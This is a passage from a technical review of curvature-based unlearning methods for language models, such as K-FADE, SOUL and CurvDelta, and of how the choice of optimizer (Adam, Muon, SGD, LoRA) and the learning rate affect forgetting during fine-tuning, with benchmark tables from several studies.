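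| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The condition number is 100 in every row, yet the damage from the better step ranges from 0.495 to 50. The condition number therefore limits how much preconditioning can reduce the damage, but it doesn't determine how much damage remains.

The case in the first row resembles the problem of over-refusal. If the gradient of refusal training lies mostly in directions that matter for harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, the preconditioner has no direction to use that would do less damage.

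The calculation measures damage by KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the starting model. A developer who cares about the loss on the retain set also has to consider that loss's gradient. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive the smallest first-order rise in retain loss for a required gain on the forget set when the length of each step is limited. They prove that if the required gain is a fraction $q$ of the largest gain possible within that limit, the retain loss must rise when the cosine between the forget and retain gradients exceeds $\sqrt{1-q^2}$. If $q$ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.8. A developer can check this before each step, but passing once doesn't guarantee that later steps will pass.

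### Damping

A Fisher matrix estimated from data usually has many eigenvalues at or near zero, so its inverse is very large or doesn't exist. Damping replaces $F^{-1}$ with $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$, with a small $\lambda > 0$. This is equivalent to adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|\delta\|^2$ to the damage, which penalizes movement even in directions that appear flat.

If we add a third weight to the example, with eigenvalue 0.0001 and a forget gradient of only 0.01, the undamped step moves it by about 50 units to cut the predicted damage from 0.495 to 0.249. The quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold over such a distance, so this reduction probably wouldn't occur. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight moves by about 1 unit and the predicted damage is 0.485, so damping gives up most of the predicted reduction.

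Very strong damping reduces the update to a plain gradient step, because $\lambda$ is then much larger than all the eigenvalues. The right amount of damping also depends on the scale of the matrix, so values from different papers aren't comparable. McKinney and colleagues used values between $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-8}$.

*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) reports unlearning runs at several damping levels. The competition task was to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget documents and personal details, and this entry used only the diagonal of the retain set's Fisher matrix. MMLU accuracy was about 48% with damping of 0.001 and 0.0008, but 35.4% with damping of 0.00005, which was below the competition's minimum of 37.1%. The run with the least damping also had the highest learning rate and the most passes through the data, so we can't tell how much of the drop in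 accuracy came from the weaker damping.

### The Kronecker-factored approximation

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Merullo and colleagues used to find flat components, also makes the inverse practical to compute. It treats each weight matrix separately and builds that matrix's block of $F$ from two small factors, $A$ from the inputs $a$ and $B$ from the gradients $b$ at the outputs. It can separate the factors this way because the gradient for one token is the outer product $b\,a^{\top}$, and K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $b$ vary independently.

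Inverting the two factors inverts the whole block. If $\Gamma$ is the forget gradient reshaped to match the weight matrix, the undamped update is proportional to $B^{-1}\,\Gamma\,A^{-1}$.

For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million.

The independence assumption can fail badly. For example, suppose a single weight's input $a$ and output gradient $b$ both equal 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The weight's true curvature is the average of $(ab)^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of $a^2$ and $b^2$ and gets 4. If $a$ and $b$ were each 2 on half of the tokens but never on the same ones, the true curvature would be 0 and K-FAC would still give 4. An extension called EK-FAC gives the correct curvature in both cases because it makes a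 second pass through the data and directly measures the average squared gradient along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors.

McKinney and colleagues timed EK-FAC on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the running time grew roughly in proportion to model size. Earlier researchers had applied it to a model with 52 billion parameters.

### K-FADE on hazardous knowledge

McKinney and colleagues combined these pieces in a method called K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure). They tested it on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They ran only eight steps, four on biology papers and four on cybersecurity text. At each step, they used 2,500 forget passages and recomputed the curvature on the retain set. The retain set for biology was 4,000 Wikipedia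 passages, and for cybersecurity they added 4,000 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity retain data. They updated only the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6.

The forget objective was $\log\big((1-p)/p\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token, instead of the usual $-\log p$. When the model is almost certain of the token, the slope of $-\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is close to zero, while the slope of $\log\big((1-p)/p\big)$ stays at $-1$.

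They compared K-FADE with RMU, which scrambles the model's hidden states on forget data, and with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). ELM trains the model towards harmless, fluent answers on the forget topics and adds a KL penalty on the retain set.

| | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL on Alpaca (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
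| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought the hazardous scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so weaker unlearning doesn't explain K-FADE's lower divergence. K-FADE's confidence interval (0.024 to 0.035) doesn't overlap with RMU's (0.044 to 0.061). The curvature computation didn't use Alpaca instructions, so the protection extended beyond the retain text.

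The comparison doesn't isolate the preconditioner, because K-FADE also differs from the other methods in its loss and number of steps. The comparison also uses the published RMU and ELM models unchanged, and these hadn't been tuned for low KL divergence on Alpaca.

The quadratic forecast can also be far from the measured damage, as it is for K-FADE. K-FADE's step-size rule makes $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ equal to a chosen $\alpha^2$, so each step should add a divergence of $\alpha^2/2$ on the retain set if the approximate matrix is accurate. K-FADE used $\alpha = 0.002$ for biology and $0.005$ for cybersecurity. Even if all eight steps pointed the same way, the total would be about 0.0004 nats, roughly a seventieth of the 0.029 measured on Alpaca. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different text and the code may scale the matrix differently from a per-token divergence,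 but it suggests that the formula is better at choosing a direction than at predicting the amount of damage.

### The damaged tail

K-FADE's average divergence is low, but some answers changed greatly. When asked to describe how a virus enters a host cell, the unlearned model wrote "A virus" and then repeated the syllable "Ant" between brackets, an answer with a divergence of 17.8. The model also produced gibberish when asked to compare two DNA sequences, one of them from a gene for haemoglobin. If only one answer in a thousand had a divergence of 17, those answers would add 0.017 to the average, more than half of K-FADE's figure.

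McKinney and colleagues found that K-FADE and RMU had similar tails of badly damaged answers, and that K-FADE's advantage came from changing ordinary answers less. ELM had a smaller tail but changed nearly every answer slightly. The ELM model also lost some programming ability. When asked about the entry point of a simple C program, it responded with "fun facts" about an astronomer.

The pattern fits the theory, because the least-damage update minimises average damage, so it can still severely damage performance on a few prompts if they barely contribute to the retain set's Fisher matrix. General Wikipedia text contains little virology. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses the simpler case of a linear regression model unlearning one data point by gradient ascent. The excess error relative to retraining is concentrated on retained points whose representations align with the forgotten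 one. For hazardous biology, such points would include harmless questions about cells and genes.

The obvious remedy is to add such questions to the retain set, but unlearning would then take more compute. If the forget gradient lies mostly in directions the model also uses for harmless biology, even the best update will do considerable damage.

### Forgetting fictitious authors

TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, allows a cleaner test. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about these authors, then apply an unlearning method to make it forget 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can easily train a reference model on data that excludes the forgotten ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for whether the unlearned and reference models differ in how they treat true and false answers about those authors. A value near 1 means the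 test found no difference between the models.

McKinney and colleagues applied a single K-FADE step to Llama-2-7B and obtained the results below for the 10% forget set. The last column shows the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers about authors it should have remembered. SimNPO is a first-order method that trains the model to treat the answers it should forget as bad ones.

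| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

K-FADE did best among these methods, but the utility score understates its side effects. Utility was only slightly below the reference model's, while overlap on the retained authors was about half the reference level. Scores on real authors and world facts, which also count towards utility, were much closer to the reference. The damage was again concentrated on the nearest neighbours of the forgotten data.

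High forget quality doesn't guarantee fluent answers either. K-FADE scored 0.87 with the 5% forget set, but when asked which genre one forgotten author writes in, it mostly repeated her first name. The reference model gave a plausible but wrong answer, "horror."

### Why the approximation matters

The most direct evidence that the preconditioner matters is an ablation on a smaller model, Phi-1.5, in which McKinney and colleagues kept the single-step method and changed only the curvature matrix. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, but a diagonal matrix did much worse. It could eventually reach a high forget quality, but only with a much larger divergence on the retain set and lower utility.

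A diagonal approximation ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, which matter in a rotated version of the earlier example. If the curvatures of 100 and 1 lie along the diagonals between the two weight axes instead of along the axes themselves, the Fisher matrix has 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 off the diagonal. A diagonal preconditioner then scales both weights equally, so it gives the plain gradient step, which does damage of 12.6. Preconditioning with the full matrix still gives the step that does 0.495.

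The researchers also found that including the forget set when computing the curvature generally made the updates less selective. This makes sense because the matrix then penalizes changes to the answers being forgotten, which shortens the step in some of the directions needed for unlearning.

### SOUL, an earlier second-order method

*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to apply second-order optimization to unlearning in language models, and it used the diagonal approximation. It starts from influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would change if some training examples had been absent. The estimate is one step of the form $H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Because a single step relies on strong approximations, *SOUL* instead takes many small steps with the Sophia optimizer, which divides each weight's update by an estimate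 of that weight's curvature and then clips the result.

Jia and colleagues tested Sophia on TOFU with a Llama-2-7B chat model. Sophia reduced accuracy on the forgotten authors to 10.25%, compared with 72.75% for ordinary optimization of the same gradient-difference objective. Accuracy was lower with Sophia on the retained authors (72.25% versus 76.5%) but higher on real authors (78% versus 71%). They reported a perfect forget quality of 1.00.

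McKinney and colleagues tested the method on TOFU and measured a forget quality of about $6 \times 10^{-14}$. The two papers define forget quality differently. Jia and colleagues give a model a higher score the more differently it treats forgotten and retained authors, whereas McKinney and colleagues give it a higher score the more it resembles a model that never saw the forgotten authors. A model that answers questions about forgotten authors with a string of brackets, as McKinney and colleagues' model did in one example, scores very high under the first definition and very low under the second.

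McKinney and colleagues also tried to replicate SOUL on hazardous knowledge. They found that SOUL reduced MMLU scores significantly more than their other baselines did at the same level of biology unlearning. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures, but the result agrees with their ablation, in which diagonal curvature protected the retain set poorly.

### Confining updates to flat directions

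Instead of shrinking movement in sharp directions, a method can forbid it. *CrispEdit* (2026), a method for editing facts, uses K-FAC to find the low-curvature directions and projects each gradient onto them. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, build the projection into the weight change itself:

$$\Delta W = P_{\text{out}}\;\Theta\;P_{\text{in}}.$$

The optimizer trains $\Theta$, and the two fixed projections remove the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors from the weight change. Projecting the gradient instead doesn't guarantee this, because Adam rescales every weight separately and can reintroduce the removed directions. In a comparison with the same projections, constraining the weight change gave better forgetting and higher utility than constraining the gradient.

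Xiao and colleagues also ran a control on TOFU, confining updates to the same number of low-curvature, high-curvature or random directions. With low-curvature directions, the model forgot more as the learning rate rose, and its utility stayed steady. With high-curvature or random directions, it lost utility at the highest learning rate and still forgot less. The benefit of low-curvature updates therefore doesn't come only from restricting the number of dimensions.

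Protecting the retain set explains why utility stays steady, but not why flat directions would also make forgetting easier. Merullo and colleagues found that removing flat components hurt recitation of memorised text most, which suggests an answer. If facts about TOFU's fictitious authors also depend on flat directions, much of what the model is meant to forget lies in the low-curvature space. In that case, curvature-based unlearning may work less well for abilities that share sharp directions with the rest of the model.

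On the 10% forget set with Llama-3.1-8B, CurvDelta cut the probability of the forgotten answers from 99.2% to 6.5%, while utility rose slightly from 62.7 to 63.2. Unconstrained fine-tuning on the same objective left the probability at 14.4% and utility at 38.9. Results were weaker on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning real text. After a model unlearned the Harry Potter books, its score for related knowledge that it should have kept fell from 69.1 to 55.8, compared with 68.6 for a model retrained without the books.

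Xiao and colleagues compared the K-FAC damage estimate with the measured KL divergence on the retain set. The estimate was lower than the measured divergence, as it seems to have been for K-FADE, but both rose with the learning rate and fell as the method protected more directions. This shows only limited success at ranking runs by damage, because almost any measure of the weight change would rise with the learning rate.

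### Whether low damage conflicts with durability

Forgotten material may return when a model is trained further or compressed to use fewer bits per weight. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Downgrade to Upgrade* that less precise optimizers often made unlearning last longer. They compared Sophia, Adam, versions of Adam that keep only coarse gradient information, and zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient by randomly perturbing the weights and observing how the loss changes. After compression, the models unlearned with Sophia recovered more of the forgotten material than the others.

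The zeroth-order method was the most durable of the single optimizers but unlearned less completely and often did more damage. Lang and colleagues therefore alternated it with Adam. The table compares this hybrid with Adam alone on two MUSE tasks. Recall means verbatim reproduction of the text the model was meant to forget.

| Task and optimizer | Recall before and after compression | Retained knowledge | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
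|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, original model | 99.8, 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Books, Adam | 0, 60.5 | 46.0 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| Books, hybrid | 0, 0 | 48.5 | 30.8 | 24.2 |
| News, original model | 58.4, 34.2 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 42.7 |
| News, Adam | 0.9, 34.0 | 43.4 | 52.4 | 37.5 |
| News, hybrid | 8.9, 8.4 | 38.9 | 49.7 | 35.7 |

(The books rows use the gradient-difference objective and the news rows use NPO, a method related to SimNPO.)

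For the books, the hybrid was much more durable but did heavy damage outside the benchmark. Its scores on commonsense completion and science questions dropped close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the model kept slightly more knowledge related to the books than with Adam. For the news articles, the hybrid was also much more durable, and the extra damage was only a few points. The results on hazardous knowledge depended on the unlearning method. With RMU, the average score on three general tests was 53.4 for Adam and 48.9 for the hybrid, but with NPO it was 33.1 for Adam and 35.9 for the hybrid.

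These experiments don't show that imprecision itself makes unlearning last. Lang and colleagues searched over higher learning rates for the zeroth-order and hybrid methods than for Adam, and they cite earlier evidence that a higher learning rate alone improves resistance to compression. They also didn't test K-FAC, and results from Sophia, which uses only diagonal curvature, are weak evidence about a method that computes the retain set's curvature more fully.

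The mathematics gives no general reason why limiting damage should conflict with surviving compression. Compression can erase a weight change that is small compared with the rounding error, but the least-damage step is never shorter than the plain gradient step with the same first-order gain, because the plain gradient step is the shortest change that achieves that gain. In the two-weight example, the plain gradient step has length 0.71 and the least-damage step has length 0.99.

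The change made by the least-damage step should persist through some kinds of further training. If a direction $v$ has zero curvature on the retain set, the average of $(g_x^{\top}v)^2$ over the retained examples' gradients $g_x$ is zero, so every such gradient is perpendicular to $v$. Further training on the retain set would therefore not undo a change along $v$, at least at first. Gradients from material close to the forget set need not be perpendicular to $v$, so training on that material could undo the change.

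McKinney and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. After brief further training on Wikipedia text, the ELM and RMU models returned to their original scores on hazardous biology, while the K-FADE model resisted relearning best. K-FADE failed when the training text was more closely related to the forgotten material, and the researchers conclude that it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

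A developer who keeps control of the weights can also store the weight change from unlearning and add it again after each round of fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues found that this restored much of the unlearning, even after training on the forgotten material, and that it worked better with K-FADE's weight change than with RMU's or ELM's.

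## Forgetting under Adam, Muon, SGD and LoRA

The unlearning methods above rescale the gradient with curvature from the retain set. Ordinary optimizers rescale it using only the gradients of the new task, so nothing in their formulas is designed to protect the behaviour to be preserved. They can still differ in how much damage they do, because their steps go in different directions.

### How each optimizer reshapes an update

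Let $M$ be a running average of recent gradients for one weight matrix, $S$ the running average of their squares, entry by entry, and $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ the singular value decomposition of $M$. Leaving out small corrections, the three main optimizers change the matrix by

$$\text{SGD: } -\eta M, \qquad \text{Adam: } -\eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{S}}, \qquad \text{Muon: } -\eta\,UV^{\top}.$$

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) keeps the gradient's proportions. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's recent size, which roughly equalizes the steps of individual weights. AdamW, the usual version, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Muon is a newer optimizer that developers have used to pretrain models with up to a trillion parameters. It sets all the singular values of the step to about 1. Muon updates only the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and Adam updates the other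 parameters.

LoRA restricts the weight change to a product of two thin matrices, which Adam or Muon trains. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 leaves about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how many directions the change can use, but a change along one sharp direction is enough to do damage.

Suppose the new task's gradient for a small layer is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

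with singular values 9 and 1. The first SGD step is proportional to $G$, Adam's has four equal entries, and Muon's is proportional to the identity matrix. The table scales each step to lower the new loss by 1 to first order. It measures damage as half the squared change in the layer's output, for three possible inputs of length 1 from the old behaviour.

| Old input | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
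| (1, 0) | 0.0030 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.0060 | 0.0062 | 0.0050 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.00007 | 0 | 0.0050 |

Muon does the same damage on every old input because its step treats all input directions equally. Adam does more damage than Muon on one input and none on another. The safest optimizer depends on the old inputs, which don't appear in any of the three formulas.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

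In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu and colleagues argue that the optimizer used in pretraining shapes those inputs. They pretrained GPT-2-small (about 123 million parameters) once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both versions with each optimizer on mathematics, general instructions and code. They measured forgetting as the final loss on held-out pretraining text.

They tried four or five learning rates for each combination and evaluated checkpoints during training and at the end. For each method, they kept the checkpoints on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other checkpoint of the same method beat on both learning and forgetting.

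On all three datasets, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well, but forgot significantly more than models fine-tuned with the matching optimizer at the same level of learning. For every LoRA checkpoint, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The mathematics experiments used five learning rates for each LoRA rank and four for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning's advantage there didn't come from trying more learning rates.

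AdamW also gave the best frontier when Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on mathematics. But that model was pretrained with AdamW, and there was no Muon-pretrained model of suitable size for comparison. The larger experiment therefore can't distinguish the benefit of matching optimizers from a general advantage of AdamW in fine-tuning.

### The curvature-matching explanation

Liu and colleagues explain the result with the quadratic formula for damage. They approximate each layer's curvature by the average of $xx^{\top}$, where $x$ is the layer's input on pretraining text. Under this approximation, forgetting is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W x\|^2$, which is the damage in the table above averaged over these inputs.

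Of all steps with the same first-order gain on the new task, Adam's first step has the smallest maximum entry. This suits sparse inputs, which have only a few large entries, because each output then changes by only a few small amounts. Muon's step has the smallest maximum singular value, which limits the output change for any input of a given length. Measured layer inputs were much sparser in the AdamW-pretrained model than in the Muon-pretrained one. In the table, Adam does less damage than Muon on the sparse input (1, 0) and more on the dense input (0.71, 0.71).

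The dense input (0.71, −0.71) shows that sparsity isn't enough to settle the matter, since Adam does no damage there. Their theorem needs stronger assumptions:

- The simplified formula for forgetting is accurate.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the new task's loss is linear in the change.
- The weight change and the old inputs line up, so the output change is close to the largest that their sizes allow.
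- Pretraining with an optimizer makes the layer's inputs small in the norm that suits that optimizer, and fine-tuning shapes the output changes in a similar way.

Even with these assumptions, the theorem supports only half of the experimental result. It shows that for an AdamW-pretrained model, AdamW is close to the best choice among a set of optimizers that includes Muon. For a Muon-pretrained model, it compares Muon only with optimizers that measure a layer's outputs by a norm between ℓ1 (the sum of absolute values) and ℓ2 (Euclidean length). This excludes Adam, which uses the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value). The theorem also holds only up to an unspecified constant factor, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for the mismatched optimizer.

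Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) later found a similar asymmetry when they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on school mathematics in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. On AdamW-pretrained models, AdamW gave the better frontier at every amount of pretraining data tested. On Muon-pretrained models, the two optimizers' frontiers were close, and neither was consistently better.

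### Muon on AdamW-pretrained models

The case against using Muon on an AdamW-pretrained model is stronger. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems and then tested it on five commonsense benchmarks, using the learning rate that worked best on the mathematics task for each method.

| Method | School mathematics | Commonsense |
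|---|---|---|
| Original model | not reported | 63.5 |
| Adam, all weights | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Muon, all weights | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Adam, LoRA | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Muon, LoRA | 59.6 | 56.9 |

In full fine-tuning, models trained with Muon learned less mathematics than those trained with Adam and forgot more, so better learning can't explain the greater forgetting. LoRA nearly closed the gap between the two optimizers in mathematics and narrowed it in commonsense. Qu and colleagues think this is because LoRA limits how far Muon can disturb the pretrained weights. At ranks well above the one used here, where LoRA is closer to full fine-tuning, LoRA models forgot faster with Muon than with Adam.

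They also measured how far the weights turned from their original direction. On the mathematics and code tasks, this distance was 5.6 to 7.4 times as large for Muon as for Adam when all the weights were trained, and Muon also forgot more. With LoRA, the distance predicted the wrong order, because Muon still forgot slightly more than Adam even though its distance was only 0.2 to 0.8 times as large.

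A comparison at equal fine-tuning loss gave a larger gap. In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tried 11 learning rates for each optimizer. Among each optimizer's runs that reached a common loss on the new data, they selected the one with the lowest loss on general web text. The table gives the rise in that loss, calculated from their results.

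| New data | GPT-2 small: AdamW | GPT-2 small: Muon | Pythia-70M: AdamW | Pythia-70M: Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.137 | 0.372 | 0.382 | 0.846 |
| Mathematics | 0.246 | 0.382 | 0.386 | 0.949 |
| Music | 0.106 | 0.115 | 0.158 | 0.217 |
| Chat | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.373 |

On average, Muon-type methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on GPT-2 small and 2.1 times as much on Pythia-70M. But the ratio depended heavily on the new data. On GPT-2 small, Muon caused 2.7 times as much forgetting as AdamW after training on code, but only about 8% more after training on music.

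It's unclear what this experiment compares. According to the description, every run started from the same AdamW-pretrained model, but the results list a different starting loss for each optimizer, and the captions refer to models pretrained with different optimizers. An earlier stage of the study continued pretraining the released weights with each optimizer. If fine-tuning started from those models, the comparison mixes the effects of the two stages. AdamW's and Muon's starting losses differed by only 0.013 at most, but SGD's was clearly higher. Geetika and colleagues therefore mark the SGD runs as not comparable, even though they had the smallest rises in loss.

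### The amount of pretraining data

A developer who also chooses the pretraining optimizer has to compare whole pipelines. Li and colleagues did this with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters. Muon-pretrained models had the better frontier when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW-pretrained models overtook them with enough data, even though Muon reached a lower pretraining loss at every amount of data.

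The reversal came sooner in larger models. When the models were fine-tuned on mathematics questions from Stack Exchange, it came at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and at 10 for the 600-million-parameter model. A standard estimate of the compute-optimal ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model passed the reversal before reaching that ratio.

This reversal concerns which base model to start from, so it doesn't contradict the evidence for AdamW on AdamW-pretrained models. Li and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, measured forgetting by the final loss on pretraining text, so a base model with a low starting loss can score better even if fine-tuning raises its loss more.

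Adding random noise to the weights raised the loss more for Muon-pretrained models at every model size and amount of data in the main comparison, and the gap grew with more data. For small amounts of noise, this test roughly measures average curvature over random directions. The noise was scaled to the norm of each weight matrix, so moving scale from one layer to another wouldn't change the result. Muon's lower starting loss seems to explain its early advantage, since it outweighed this greater sensitivity when there was little data but no longer did with more.

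They also propose a measure that requires no change to the weights. For each token that the model predicts correctly, the margin-to-spread ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{z_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}(z_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{sd}(z_{\text{wrong}})},$$

where $z$ stands for the logits. If the correct logit is 12 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 6. Across 72 pretrained models, the typical ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of weight noise needed to raise the loss by a fixed amount.

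The ratio also shifted from favouring Muon to favouring AdamW as pretraining data increased, though not necessarily at the same amount of data as in the fine-tuning results. Li and colleagues prove this shift only for one step of plain gradient descent in a simple linear memory. When they replaced gradient descent with a sign-based stand-in for AdamW, Muon kept the higher ratio over the whole range they tested.

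Like the largest eigenvalue, the ratio depends only on the starting model, so it could help a developer choose between base models but not between safety datasets or fine-tuning recipes.

### Learning rate and the dispute over LoRA

Changing the learning rate can make as large a difference as changing the optimizer. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Among checkpoints with the same training loss, those trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original model's.

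To explain this, they measured the turning and the loss along individual training steps. The turning grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss showed diminishing returns. Suppose a step of size $a$ turns the representations by $a$ and lowers the loss by $a - a^2/2$. A step of 0.1 then produces about 1.05 units of turning per unit of loss reduction, and a step of 1 produces 2. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss with less turning, provided that turns in successive large steps don't cancel out.

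Rofin and colleagues argue that update size can't trivially explain the gap, because models with equal training loss have moved equally far with respect to the new task. But their weights may have moved different distances. A higher learning rate could have produced a larger weight change, and the quadratic formula would then predict more damage even with the same curvature.

The choice of learning rate can reverse the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced this on Llama-2-7B when they gave each method the learning rate that produced its best mathematics score. When they used smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA.

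Both results can be correct. A developer who always uses the best learning rate for the new task will probably see less forgetting with LoRA. One who is willing to give up a little performance on the new task may do better by training all the weights at a lower learning rate. LoRA's results also depended on the learning rate. In the reproduction, LoRA forgot more at rank 64 than at rank 256, mainly because training at rank 256 diverged at the largest learning rate and so had to use a smaller one.

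The same issue affects Qu and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. With Adam, LoRA learned less mathematics and forgot less, but full fine-tuning might have matched that result at a lower learning rate. With Muon, LoRA learned more than full fine-tuning and still forgot less, which is harder to attribute to gentler training.

Learning rates also matter in pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and Rofin and colleagues argue that this lets the model settle in a sharper region. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. That limits the top eigenvalue to 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and to 2,000 at 0.001. They acknowledge that no one has definitively shown that language models follow this pattern, since language model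 training is noisy and uses adaptive optimizers. Their argument does fit the finding of Watts and colleagues that pretraining for flatness reduces later forgetting.

Sharpness-aware methods seem less effective when developers apply them later in training. In experiments by Geetika and colleagues, the best sharpness-aware version of Muon reduced average forgetting by 16% on GPT-2 small, but on Pythia-70M every version was within 1% of ordinary Muon.

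A more direct approach is to vary the learning rate with the training loss. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the forgetting at each step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate must double to keep the bound constant. Refusal training on a model that rarely refuses starts with a high loss, so under this rule the learning rate would start low.

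### From general ability to over-refusal

All of these comparisons measure general ability, using either loss on ordinary text or benchmark scores. Even Rofin and colleagues, who fine-tuned on harmlessness data, did not measure over-refusal.

The theory behind the optimizer comparisons also omits the main cause of over-refusal. Liu and colleagues assume that the preserved loss has no slope, whereas refusal training changes the refusal margin on harmless prompts to first order. If the optimizer multiplies the average harmful gradient $\bar g$ by a preconditioner $P$, the change in margin becomes

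$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g' - g,\; P\bar g\rangle,$$

where $g'$ and $g$ are again the gradients for refusing the harmless prompt and for answering it.

The choice of optimizer can even reverse the sign of the margin change. Suppose $\bar g = (1, 0.01)$ and $g' - g = (0.2, -1)$. A plain gradient step changes the margin by $0.19\eta$, which makes refusal more likely. Adam's first step replaces $\bar g$ with $(1, 1)$ and changes the margin by $-0.8\eta$, which makes refusal less likely. Such a reversal requires the harmless prompt to depend heavily on weights that barely affect the harmful ones, which is less likely when the prompts closely resemble each other. But a forecast based on raw gradient couplings could rank prompts wrongly if the developer trains with Adam or Muon.

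## Output divergence compared with weight-space measures as predictors

Every predictor so far starts from weights, gradients or curvature. A rival view is that the route through weight space hardly matters, and that damage depends on how far the model's outputs move. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed the best-known version, which they call an empirical forgetting law. It relates forgetting to the forward KL divergence on the new task,

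$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. The attraction is that a developer needs no data on the abilities at risk, only prompts from the new task. The measure requires a trained model, so it can rank runs or monitor one in progress, but it can't forecast the damage before training starts.

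### The experiment with digits and clothing

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. The network only had to get the parity of each digit right, so any even label was correct for an image of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing.

Because several labels are correct, two runs can reach the same accuracy with very different outputs. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% for some image. A run that doesn't change these probabilities has a divergence of zero. A run trained to always answer 0 might end with 96% on that label and 1% on each of the other four, which is just as accurate but has a divergence of 2.08 nats.

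The researchers trained models with two versions of reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning on three sets of labels. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. Using 15 learning rates and including mid-training checkpoints gave about 500 models per method. The researchers then fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate predictor. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each fitted curve explains.

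| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
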